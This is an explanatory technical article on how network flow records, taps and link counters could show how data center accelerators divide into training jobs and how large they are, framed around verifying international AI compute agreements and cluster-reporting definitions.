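# Inferring AI job boundaries and cluster size from data center network traffic

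## How training jobs use a network, and what a verifier could observe

Inferring job boundaries from network traffic means using records of which machines sent data to which to work out how the chips in a data center are divided into separate computing jobs and how many chips each job uses. The largest AI models do not fit in one chip's memory and would take too long to train on one chip, so they are trained on hundreds or thousands of *accelerators*, chips built for AI computation such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The inference is possible because accelerators training the same model have to exchange data throughout training, while those working on unrelated jobs do not. It could be useful under proposed international agreements on AI, where an inspector might need to tell one very large training run from many small ones in the same building.

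### From accelerator to network

Accelerators sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, and exchange data within the server over special short-range links such as Nvidia's NVLink. A group of accelerators joined this way is a *scale-up domain*, which can extend beyond a single server. Nvidia's NVL72 system links 72 accelerators in one rack with copper cable, and Google's TPU pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators before any traffic has to leave the pod, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026.

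Beyond the domain, the *scale-out network* connects servers or racks through network cards, switches and (mostly) optical fiber. It is slower than the network within the domain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives speeds of terabytes per second for links between individual accelerators and around 100 gigabytes per second for links between servers. Many data centers also run a separate network for all other traffic, such as training data, saved copies of the model, monitoring, and contact with the outside world.

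In many clusters, each accelerator in a server has its own network port, and accelerators at the same position in different servers connect through the same switch or switch group. These accelerators form a *rail*. For example, accelerator 3 in one server has a short path to accelerator 3 in another. This layout affects the traffic graph, as described in a later section.

### What each kind of parallelism sends

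In one *training step*, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model, compute each parameter's *gradient* (a number giving the direction and size of the adjustment needed), and update the parameters. Engineers have four common ways to divide this work. All four require accelerators to exchange data, mostly through *collectives*, operations in which a group of accelerators combine or share data.

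With *data parallelism*, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Before each model update, the accelerators sum their gradients with an all-reduce, a collective operation that leaves the same total on each of them. A common variant stores only a slice of the model on each accelerator and fetches the other slices as needed, which raises traffic by about half.

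*Pipeline parallelism* puts successive layers of the model on different accelerators. Each stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage and receives the corresponding gradients back. *Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the accelerators must combine partial results several times per layer. *Expert parallelism* applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks one or a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). The experts sit on different accelerators, so tokens travel to their chosen experts and back in an exchange called all-to-all.

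*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the sizes for a small model of about 128 million parameters on eight accelerators. Current models are far larger, but the four types still differ in rhythm in the same ways.

| Type | What the accelerators send | How often | Between whom | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for the whole model | Once per training step | All copies of the model | 256 MB to combine |
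| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | Every batch, usually in smaller pieces | Neighboring stages | 50 MB each way |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four all-reduces per layer, 1.5 to 3 milliseconds apart | Accelerators sharing the layer | 50 MB to combine each time |
| Expert | Tokens' activations, out and back | Four all-to-alls per expert layer | Accelerators hosting the experts | 44 MB sent per accelerator each time |

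Large runs combine several of these kinds of parallelism. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 32 accelerators with four pipeline stages, tensor-parallel groups of two and data-parallel groups of four. Each accelerator belongs to one stage, one tensor-parallel group and one data-parallel group. No single all-reduce of gradients or activations includes all 32, but the overlapping groups link the accelerators into one job.

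The placement of these groups determines how much of the traffic an observer outside the servers could record. Tensor parallelism requires so much communication that engineers usually keep each tensor-parallel group within one server, and *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (2026) adds that expert-parallel groups tend to be small and local. In the models that Li and colleagues measured, with 39 to 145 billion parameters, tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of all bytes, which an outside observer would miss if each group stayed within one server. The traffic that enters the scale-out network is mostly data-parallel, which *MonkeyTree* (2026) puts at 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model.

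The traffic between servers is the informative part because it shows which servers are working together. The unseen traffic inside each server would mostly confirm that its accelerators work together, which is safe to assume when one job fills the server but not when two jobs share it.

### A ring all-reduce with four accelerators

The all-reduce shapes the traffic graph more than any other operation does. Suppose accelerators A, B, C and D each hold S bytes of gradients and all need the sum. For large transfers, communication software usually arranges the accelerators in a ring, in which A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. This takes less traffic than having each accelerator send all its gradients to the other three, which would require 3S bytes per accelerator. In the ring, each accelerator cuts its gradients into four chunks of S/4 bytes.

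For example, the first chunk might be a single number, with the value 3 at A, 1 at B, 4 at C and 2 at D. In the first round, A sends its 3 to B, which adds its own 1 to get 4. In the second, B sends that 4 to C, which adds its own 4 to get 8. In the third, C sends the 8 to D, which adds its own 2 to get the full sum, 10. The other three chunks are summed the same way at the same time, each from a different starting point, so every link in the ring is busy in every round.

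After three rounds each accelerator holds the finished sum for one chunk. Three more rounds pass the finished sums along (D to A, A to B and B to C for the first chunk) until every accelerator has all four. Each has then sent six chunks of S/4 bytes, or 1.5S. With N members, each half of the operation takes N−1 rounds and each chunk is S/N bytes, so the number of bytes each member sends is

**2(N−1)S/N**

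For the eight accelerators and 256 MB in the table, that comes to 448 MB each.

The formula implies that the volume one accelerator sends is a poor guide to the size of its group. A member of a two-accelerator ring sends S bytes, a member of a 64-accelerator ring sends 1.97S, and no ring reaches 2S. In a ring, A and C may also never exchange data directly, even though they are training the same model. The software chooses the communication pattern, and for small messages it may use a tree instead of a ring. A tree moves the same total, 2(N−1)S, but between different pairs of accelerators.

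### From transfers to a graph

A *flow record* is an entry giving the source, destination, start time, duration and bytes of one transfer. Adding up the records for a chosen time window gives a *flow matrix*, a table of the bytes each endpoint sent to each other endpoint. Here is the matrix for one ring all-reduce of 256 MB among the four accelerators, with senders in rows, receivers in columns and sizes in megabytes:

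| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 384 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 384 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 384 |
| **D** | 384 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *communication graph* is a drawing of the same matrix. Each endpoint is a node, and each entry above zero is a line, or edge, weighted by the number of bytes.

```
A ---384---> B
^            |
|            |
384         384
|            |
|            v
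D <---384--- C
```

Suppose the same four accelerators had been training two separate models of the same size, A with B and C with D. With N = 2, the formula gives 256 MB, so each accelerator would send 256 MB to its partner, and every other entry would be zero. The graph would have two disconnected parts, one for each job.

Real matrices are larger, and most of their entries are zero. In the 32-accelerator job above, an accelerator in a middle pipeline stage sends data to its tensor-parallel partner, the next accelerator in its data-parallel ring, and one accelerator in each of the two neighboring stages. If every collective runs as a single ring, that accelerator's row has four nonzero entries out of a possible 31.

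The pattern is also orderly. Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 accelerators, dividing the work in two different ways, and plotted the traffic matrix for each. Pipeline traffic appeared as two diagonal lines, the tensor-parallel and data-parallel groups formed their own regular patterns, and the matrix changed with the division of work. They could derive the pattern from the configuration alone. An inspector who knew the declared configuration could do the same and compare the result with the records. Expert parallelism is less predictable because the routing depends on the text, but the four exchanges at a given layer were still either identical or the same with senders and receivers swapped.

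All this assumes complete records with one endpoint per accelerator. Switches may supply only traffic samples or byte counters, and their ports do not always correspond one-to-one with accelerators. A later section discusses these limitations.

### Why a treaty verifier might hold such records

States that agree to limit AI development will want evidence that the others comply. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider how to detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, such as a run that uses more computation than the agreement allows. Their ten methods range from satellite images to whistleblowers but do not include devices on the network. Several, including energy monitoring, could give a fair estimate of how much computing a site does, but that total would not show whether the site ran one forbidden job or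 fifty permitted ones.

Baker and colleagues filled part of that gap in July 2025. They describe six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. The second layer consists of *network taps*, devices that copy traffic, or records about it, from a link or switch port. A verifier would use the taps to check that declared jobs ran as described and that no large undeclared job ran in a known data center. The verifier would first make sure that tamper-evident taps cover every accelerator, or at least every server. The taps would then log random samples of all incoming and outgoing data, including the small programs the accelerators run. Finally, the verifier would re-run some of those programs on computers that both sides have secured, and check that the cluster executed the declared code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this last check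 "an unsolved problem."

To work out which accelerators belong to the same job, a verifier needs only addresses, times and byte counts. This can work even if the packets' contents are encrypted, because a switch normally has to read a packet's destination to forward it. The analysis might show that 8,192 accelerators declared as 32 separate jobs of 256 were exchanging gradients as one job, but it would not establish what code they ran.

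In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that coarse facts, such as the total computation behind a model or the split between training and use, reveal too little about compliance with rules like "deploy only approved models." Cankaya wants evidence that uniquely identifies each workload, which a communication graph cannot provide. The graph can help check rules about the scale of a job, but it is much less useful for rules about the job's content.

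Some experimental evidence supports rules about scale. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured traffic between two servers with two accelerators each. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second averaged when answering users' requests, excluding a burst when the model loaded. Four accelerators make a very small cluster, and training methods designed to communicate rarely would narrow the gap, but it could narrow a lot and still distinguish the two workloads.

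### Taps inside the cluster and taps on its outside connections

A tap would reveal the most on the links of individual accelerators, but it would also be hardest to install there, because that means modifying proprietary hardware that moves terabytes per second. Baker and colleagues consider network cards and switches more practical, though less of the activity is visible there. At either level, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or process it as it arrives.

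Cankaya also describes placing taps higher in the network, between racks, between pods and at the edge of the data center, and explains that a tap captures traffic that reaches its level or higher but misses traffic that stays below. A passive splitter can divert a little of the light from an optical fiber, but copying the signal on a copper link takes active electronics and probably the manufacturer's cooperation. As scale-up domains grow, more traffic stays inside them, where taps higher up miss it. Cankaya notes that if the only taps were on links between TPU pods, an entire frontier training run could finish without its traffic crossing one.

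A verifier could also tap the links between a data center and the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device that sits on every such link and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic in and out. The verifier keeps the hashes while the operator keeps the data, which the verifier can later demand for checking in a secure facility. The design is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data center. It does not directly prevent the work itself, and Cankaya and colleagues treat taps inside the cluster as an additional defense.

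Tapping a data center's connections to the outside world is cheap because they carry little traffic. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators serving a chatbot exchanges 0.77 gigabits per second with the outside world, while the links that would join the unit to others for training have a capacity of 204.8 terabits per second. Tapping the outside connections would cost under 0.01% of the price of the data center, and tapping the optical levels of the network between accelerators would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%.

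Monitoring only a building's outside links is nearly useless for grouping accelerators by job, because gradients exchanged within the building never reach those links. A site running one job on 10,000 accelerators could look the same from outside as a site running forty jobs on 250 each. A run spread over several sites is an exception, since its gradients have to travel between them. Only taps inside the cluster can supply the flow matrix.

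Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 with prototypes of some kind of physical tap. A verifier using such taps might have flow records from inside a cluster, but would not see traffic below the level where the taps sit. It might also have a list of declared jobs and the accelerators assigned to each. The question is then which accelerators worked together, leaving aside for now what an agreement would count as one job or one cluster.

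## What counts as one job and what counts as one cluster

Flow records show which accelerators exchanged data, but a law or treaty may define "job" or "cluster" by other criteria. Suppose a building holds 1,024 accelerators on one switched network. During one ten-minute period, 512 of them train model X, 256 train model Y and 256 sit idle. Both jobs read training text from the same storage server. Model X has already trained for a month on 2,000 accelerators in another city. An inspector could count the accelerators in four ways.

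| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which accelerators could communicate over the building's network? | All 1,024 |
| Which did communicate during the ten minutes, directly or through another machine? | 768 in a single group, because the storage server links the two jobs |
| Which were working on one logical job? | 512 on model X and, separately, 256 on model Y |
| Which contributed to one training run, as a rule might add it up? | 2,512 for model X, in two cities |

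Cables and switches determine which accelerators *could communicate*. An inspector can identify these accelerators from a wiring plan without recording any traffic, and the answer is the same whether the machines are busy or idle. They are the outer limit of the *cluster extent*, the set of accelerators that could work, or have worked, together in one job.

Flow records show directly which accelerators actually communicated, but the set depends on the time window. A window of a few milliseconds might contain only one transfer between two pipeline stages. A window of a week might include a server that worked on model X on Monday and model Y on Thursday, which would link the two jobs even if they shared no storage.

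A *logical job* is a set of accelerators working on one computation whose parts depend on one another. In data-parallel training, for example, each accelerator must wait for the others' gradients before its next step. Model X's job does not depend on model Y's in this way, so it could continue if Y's stopped. Accelerators in the same job can also exchange data indirectly, as when one group writes a file that another group reads.

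A law or treaty defines a *training run* as a total amount of computation, which may span months, several sites, and more than one company. Flow records from one building could supply only part of that total.

### Clusters defined by their wiring

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report large computing clusters. Until the department set its own criteria, a cluster meant machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter, transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Reaching that peak would take about 101,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second each.

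Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of fast links joins them. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between them. In graph terms, a cluster is a *connected component*, a maximal set of nodes in which a path of edges joins every pair. The nodes here are machines and the edges are cables, so the definition describes which machines could communicate.

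For example, suppose a data center has two halls with 60,000 H100s each and no fast link between them. Neither hall reaches 10^20 operations per second. One 400 Gbit/s cable between the halls would create a component of 120,000 accelerators, which the owner would have to report even if no data ever crossed the cable. This example assumes that 100 Gbit/s refers to a single link, though the order does not specify whether it means that or the total between machines.

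The Commerce Department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), kept "transitively connected" but raised the speed to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. Two sites in different cities might therefore form one cluster, although the rule still refers to "data center networking," so it is debatable whether long-distance links count.

Both texts treat training computation separately from the cluster. The order covered any *model* whose training took more than 10^26 operations, while the proposed rule covered any *training run* above that number. A developer who trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each would exceed the order's threshold, but would exceed the proposed rule's only if the two stages counted as one run. The rule defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power,"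 which includes fine-tuning but does not specify where one run ends and the next begins.

Neither definition is in force. Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The rule, whose main purpose was to carry out that order, never got past the proposal stage, according to its record in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

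### The covered chip cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and monitor smaller ones. States would have to register any hardware that counts as a "covered chip cluster" and open it to monitoring.

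In the original draft, a group of chips needs more computing capacity than 16 H100s to qualify. It must also meet any one of three conditions:

- The chips are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their hosts (the servers that contain them) exceeds 25 Gbit/s.
- The chips are "networked to perform workloads together."

The capacity limit is more than 6,000 times lower than the American one. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building, even with no cable between them. An entire data center would normally be one covered chip cluster, however many customers rented parts of it. A verifier can therefore use the definition to determine which hardware to monitor, but not to divide that hardware into jobs.

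An inspector can check location and bandwidth by looking at the equipment. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the networks inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers. They wanted to keep ordinary people from breaking the rule by accident.

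The condition about shared workloads is different because it describes a logical job. Suppose an inspector finds a server with 16 H100s in a warehouse, on an ordinary internet connection. The server is within the capacity limit and nothing else is nearby. It breaks the registration rule only if it is working with chips elsewhere, and the inspector can't tell that from the hardware or the cable. The inspector would need evidence of use, such as flow records of repeated exchanges with other sites, the software on the server, or testimony from someone involved. MIRI acknowledges that the owner of such a server could deny doing anything forbidden.

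This was a serious gap, because a developer might spread a large run over thousands of such sites with low-communication training, in which groups work alone for many steps between exchanges of updates. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, under which a group also qualifies if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s at 80 GB each. The computing limit alone would have allowed far more memory on other chips. For example, Nvidia's older A100 has a little under a third of the computing power of an H100 but can have the same 80 GB of memory. Fifty A100s with 4,000 GB between them would have been within the computing limit, but the memory limit allows only 16. With less memory, each site can hold only a smaller model or a smaller share of one.

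MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, though the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The change also gives inspectors another limit to check by counting chips, but it does not make shared workloads easier to prove. To prove them, MIRI relies on whistleblowers, tracking chips from the start, and inspections that might find links from one site to the rest, though an evader could obscure those links with misleading traffic.

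### Sweeps, restarts and fine-tuned models

Developers often run a sweep, a set of experiments that differ in only one or two settings. Suppose a company trains 64 versions of a model on 16 accelerators each, with a different learning rate for each version, and keeps the best. The experiments exchange no gradients, so by the test of dependence they are 64 logical jobs, and traffic between accelerators would correctly show 64 groups. A legal limit may still apply to all 64 together. MIRI's draft treaty includes large-scale searches of this kind in its definition of a training run, whereas the American order set its limit per model. To know that the 64 jobs belonged together, an inspector would need the company's experiment records, or perhaps traffic from a controller that started the jobs and collected their scores.

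Conversely, a rule that counts models might count one job as several. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on open-source training software, describes an experimental mode that trains several adapters at once, each with its own data and step count. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies a larger model. All the adapters share one base model on the same accelerators. The traffic would show a single job, which is the correct count.

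A run that stops and resumes on different machines is still one logical job. The first machines save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and the state of its training) to storage, and the second machines load it, perhaps weeks later. There may be no flow record that directly connects the two groups. Their traffic patterns may also differ, because *Miles v0.1* can usually resume from a checkpoint with the work divided differently among the accelerators. The machines in a job can also change without a stop. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, a company that makes programming software, kept spare servers ready while training its coding model and replaced faulty ones during the run.

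The size of a file read from storage could hint at whether new machines are resuming a training run or only loading a model to use it. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the machines need the optimizer state, which consists of running averages and high-precision parameters and takes up 12 bytes per parameter in the usual format. Loading a model just to use it takes about 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 12 terabytes compared with about 2. A tap on the storage network might record the difference, though a developer willing to lose some training progress could leave out the optimizer state.

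Fine-tuning makes the accounting harder still. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. Kimi K2.5's training finished before Cursor's began, so Cursor's traffic would not show how much computation the earlier training used. These were clearly two logical jobs, but a rule could count them as one training run or two, and a limit on total computation per model could include both. To find that total, a verifier would have to trace the model's history, for instance by matching the file one job wrote with the file the other loaded.

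### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the parts of the job run at the same time but may barely communicate. A model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and software scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Many developers use one group of accelerators, the *trainer*, to adjust the weights and another group, the *generators*, to produce the attempts. The trainer sends new weights to the generators, which send back the text of their attempts.

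The two groups have different traffic patterns. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trainer's accelerators synchronize tightly, like those in any other training job, while the generating servers can run independently of one another. If a verifier ignored the traffic between the trainer and the generating servers, the graph would show one large group and many small ones.

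Some systems make that exchange easy to see. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer sent new weights directly to every generating accelerator after every two updates, over a shared fast network. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes software that does this after every update, moving a trillion-parameter model from 256 training accelerators to 128 generating ones in 1.3 seconds. *Miles v0.1* also sends weights after every update by default, broadcasting them to all the generators. Broadcasting took 53 seconds for a model of similar size, compared with 7 seconds when many training accelerators each wrote directly to their assigned generators. A full copy of such a model is 1 to 2 terabytes, depending on the precision. Regular bursts of that size between the same two groups would be easy to detect with a well-placed tap.

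However, the tap has to be on the network that carries the exchange. *RLBoost* (2025) notes that on public clouds, the trainer and generators may be connected only by the slower front-end network, even in the same data center. Taps on the fast network between training servers would then not record the exchange.

In other systems, no traffic passes directly between the training and generating clusters. Cursor's trainer uploaded its weight changes to shared cloud storage after every step, and generating clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the generating clusters, which needed no connection to the training cluster. The model had a trillion parameters, but each upload was only a few gigabytes. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a similar use of storage for clusters that cannot exchange weights directly.

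The uploads can be this small because most weights do not change from one step to the next. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured six models and found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values changed per step, because most adjustments were too small to survive rounding to 16 bits. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that sending only the changes made uploads 79 times smaller for a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, since a full copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 87.5 minutes to move between two Amazon cloud regions. Verifiers can therefore expect traffic between trainer and generators to shrink even if nobody is trying to hide it.

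Traffic back to the trainer is usually lighter. An attempt of 32,000 tokens is about 128 kilobytes if each token is a 4-byte number. For mixture-of-experts models, some systems also send back a record of which experts processed each token, so that the trainer can use the same ones. In an example from *Miles v0.1*, that record adds about 60 megabytes per attempt, several hundred times the size of the text. For a batch of a thousand such attempts, the records would come to 60 gigabytes, which could be more than the compressed weights the trainer sends out.

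The same job can form one component or many in a traffic graph, depending on how it transfers weights. Suppose a run has 256 training accelerators and 512 generating accelerators, with the latter split into 32 independent groups of 16. If the weights are transferred directly, a graph covering a full cycle would have one component of 768 accelerators. If they are transferred through storage and the graph leaves out the storage system, it would have 33 components, the largest with 256 accelerators.

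All 768 belong to one logical job by the test of dependence, because the trainer cannot continue for long without new text from the generators, which need new weights from the trainer to improve. Leaving out the generators would miss two-thirds of the hardware in this example and a large part of the work. Generation takes over 70% of the running time for tasks with many steps, according to Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia and Aalto University. But some generators also do other work, which is a reason not to include them all. Jiang and colleagues also note that generation can run on idle accelerators that normally serve customers. Such a machine might work on the job for an hour and then go back to answering users, so a fair count would include it only for that hour.

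The question doesn't arise in some runs. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), every accelerator alternates between generating and training, so there are no separate groups and no weights to send between them.

### False merges and false splits

A *false merge* is counting two separate jobs as one, and a *false split* is counting one job as several. Suppose an agreement allows jobs of up to 1,000 accelerators without special approval. If a site runs two unrelated jobs of 600 and a verifier merges them, the operator wrongly appears to be breaking the agreement with a job of 1,200. If the site runs one unapproved job of 1,200 and the verifier splits it in half, the violation looks like two permitted jobs. Errors matter much less when they change the job count without changing whether the site appears to comply, such as merging two jobs of 100.

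A false merge weakens trust and forces inspectors to spend time investigating. The operator may have to reveal confidential details to show that the jobs are separate. Between rival states, an unfounded accusation could damage the agreement, and repeated false alarms would make a real alarm easier to dismiss. The chances for error also grow quickly with the number of jobs. A site with 50 jobs has 1,225 pairs, so a method that wrongly linked one pair in a hundred would make about 12 false links every time it ran.

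A false split causes less trouble at first than a false merge, but it can do much more harm. Nobody investigates a job that appears to be within the limit, so the error can last for the whole run, while a false merge at least prompts someone to look again. A verifier worried mainly about secret large runs should therefore accept more false merges than false splits, provided it can quickly and discreetly clear anyone wrongly flagged. But if it counts all jobs that read from a common storage server as one job, nearly every data center will appear to hold one enormous run, and the result will be useless.

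To measure either error, a verifier must first decide what the correct answer is. For the reinforcement-learning run with 768 accelerators, a report of 33 groups would correctly describe which accelerators communicate directly, but it would falsely split one logical job. A verifier who tested a method only against direct communication would give that report a perfect score.

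## From taps and counters to a flow matrix

A verifier has to fill in the flow matrix before it can group accelerators into jobs. Three kinds of records could help, listed here from most to least detailed.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored packets or full flow records | Source, destination, time and size of every transfer that passes the tap | Only traffic that never reaches the tap |
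| Sampled packets | The same details for a small random share of packets | Small or rare transfers, and exact volumes |
| Byte totals per link | How much each port sent and received | Who exchanged data with whom |

### Mirrored packets and flow records

A switch can *mirror* a port, which means it copies the packets passing through that port and sends the copies to a separate server. Software there combines the copies into flow records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used records of this kind, which also listed the switches each transfer passed through.

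The mirror needs to copy only the packet headers, which saves a lot of storage. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2* (2026), an industry standard for AI networks, gives a port speed of 800 Gbit/s or more for dedicated training clusters. At 800 Gbit/s, a link carries about 24 million 4,096-byte packets per second. Storing about 100 bytes of header from each packet would fill a one-terabyte drive in 7 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for whole packets. Flow records are smaller still, since a few dozen bytes can describe a one-gigabyte transfer.

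Some switches can build flow records themselves, but their memory can hold only a limited number of entries. Hu, Qiao and Luo calculated in *ATME* that a switch serving 30 ordinary servers would need room for 36,000 entries, when a common model could hold 1,700 per line card. Training traffic should be easier to record because each accelerator communicates with few others. In the 32-accelerator job described earlier, each accelerator sends data to only four others, so a switch serving all 32 would need about 128 entries if each pair used one connection.

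Even full records contain errors. If the network drops a packet after the mirror has copied it, the sender resends it and the record may count it twice. A busy mirror can also lose copies. More seriously for a verifier, the operator usually configures the switches and could turn off mirroring on some ports. Byte counts from independent taps on a few randomly chosen links would help detect this, because the flow records for a link should add up to roughly the tap's total.

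### Sampled packets

Suppose a switch copies each packet with probability p, independently of the others. It skips any given packet with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it skips all n packets of a transfer is

**(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)**

The approximation works when p is small, and np is the number of copies to expect. With 4,096-byte packets and a sampling rate of 1 in 32,768, the results are:

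| Transfer | Packets (n) | Expected copies (np) | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB of gradients | 244,141 | 7.45 | 0.06% |
| 100 MB | 24,414 | 0.75 | 47% |
| One 10 MB pipeline message | 2,441 | 0.07 | 93% |

The verifier can find nearly every large gradient transfer in one training step, but few of the pipeline messages. Training repeats the same transfers, however, and the chance of missing a pair depends only on how many packets it exchanges in total. The chance of missing every pipeline message between two stages falls to 1% after 62 messages, which takes about 40 seconds if the stages exchange 16 in each ten-second step. In general, a pair has to exchange about 620 MB to bring the chance down to 1%, however it divides the data into transfers. Low-communication training takes longer to detect, since a pair that exchanges 100 MB once an hour would need more than six hours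 to reach that level.

A job whose traffic forms a ring stays connected if one edge is missed, but splits into two pieces if two are missed. Suppose 1,000 accelerators form a ring and each sends 1 GB to the next in every step. Sampling a single step would miss two or more edges about 12% of the time, producing a false split. Sampling two steps would reduce the chance of a false split to less than one in ten million. Larger rings have more edges to miss, so they need slightly longer sampling windows.

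Measuring traffic volumes takes longer than detecting connections. Each copied packet represents 32,768 packets, or 134 MB, and the typical error in a count is about its square root. The 1 GB transfer yields 7 or 8 copies, give or take 3, so the size estimate could easily be off by a third. After 100 steps, the expected count is 745, give or take 27, an error of about 4%.

### Byte totals per link

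Nearly every switch counts the bytes that enter and leave each port. These counters are cheap to read, but they do not record where the bytes came from or where they went. Suppose four accelerators each send 10 GB and receive 10 GB. They could be one job communicating in a ring or two separate jobs of two accelerators each:

| Accelerator | In one ring, sends 10 GB to | In two pairs, sends 10 GB to | Total sent | Total received |
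|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| B | C | A | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| C | D | D | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| D | A | C | 10 GB | 10 GB |

The totals are identical, so we cannot tell from them whether there is one job or two. There are nine ways for each accelerator to send all its data to one other and receive from one other. Six of these form a ring of four, and three form two pairs. If accelerators can split their data among several partners, infinitely many matrices fit the totals.

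The problem is *underdetermined*, meaning it has more unknowns than independent measurements. A matrix for N accelerators has N(N − 1) unknown entries, but the ports supply only 2N totals. For 1,024 accelerators, there are over a million unknowns and 2,048 totals.

Counters on the links between switches reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. Suppose A and B connect to one switch, and C and D to another. The ring in the table would send 10 GB each way between the switches, while the two pairs would send nothing, so the verifier could tell them apart. But a ring from A to C to B to D and back to A would send 20 GB each way, and so would two separate pairs, A with C and B with D, so the verifier couldn't tell those apart.

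Qiao, Hu and Luo prove in *Efficient Traffic Matrix Estimation for Data Center Networks* that link counters can give the exact total traffic within a section of a data center, into it and out of it. Suppose the racks in one section send 100 GB to other racks and receive 100 GB, while the switches joining those racks to each other and to the rest of the building carry 130 GB. The rack counters record a byte twice if it stays in the section (once when one rack sends it and once when another receives it), while the joining switches record it once. So 200 − 130 = 70 GB stayed in the section, 30 GB left it and 30 GB entered. If no traffic entered or left for a whole week, no job could have used that network to train across the section's boundary during that week.

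### Estimating the missing entries

Engineers faced the same problem on the internet long before AI clusters existed. Estimating who sends how much to whom from link totals is called traffic-matrix estimation or *network tomography*, and *Traffic Rate Network Tomography with Higher-Order Cumulants* (2020) credits Vardi with formulating it. The basic equation is

**y = Ax**

where y is the list of link totals, x is the unknown traffic on each route, and A is a table with a 1 wherever a route uses a link and a 0 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues give an example with eight racks in which x has more than 100 entries and y has only 24.

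An estimator must therefore add an assumption about what traffic usually looks like. A popular choice is the *gravity model*, under which the traffic from i to j is proportional to i's total outgoing traffic times j's total incoming traffic. On ordinary internet-style networks, estimates typically have average errors of 10% to 25%, with errors above 100% for some flows, according to *On the IP Traffic Matrix Problem in Hybrid SDN/OSPF Networks* (2016). Network planners can often tolerate these errors because they mostly care about the largest flows.

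The gravity model is close to useless for finding jobs. It would estimate that each of the four accelerators above sends 3.3 GB to each of the other three. The resulting graph connects all four, so it would show one job even if there were two. The same would happen with any number of busy accelerators, because the model assigns some traffic to every pair in which one sends and the other receives. Hu and colleagues observed this error, which tends to cause false merges, in their simulations. They also found that a method that favors simple matrices could leave out real traffic, which tends to cause false splits.

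Tomography is also harder in data centers than on the internet. Kandula, Sengupta and colleagues (2009), in *The Nature of Data Center Traffic*, recorded about a petabyte of logs from 1,500 servers over two months and examined whether link counters could have replaced them. Qiao and colleagues report that tomography performed poorly, partly because data centers have many alternative routes and partly because servers do not behave like internet users.

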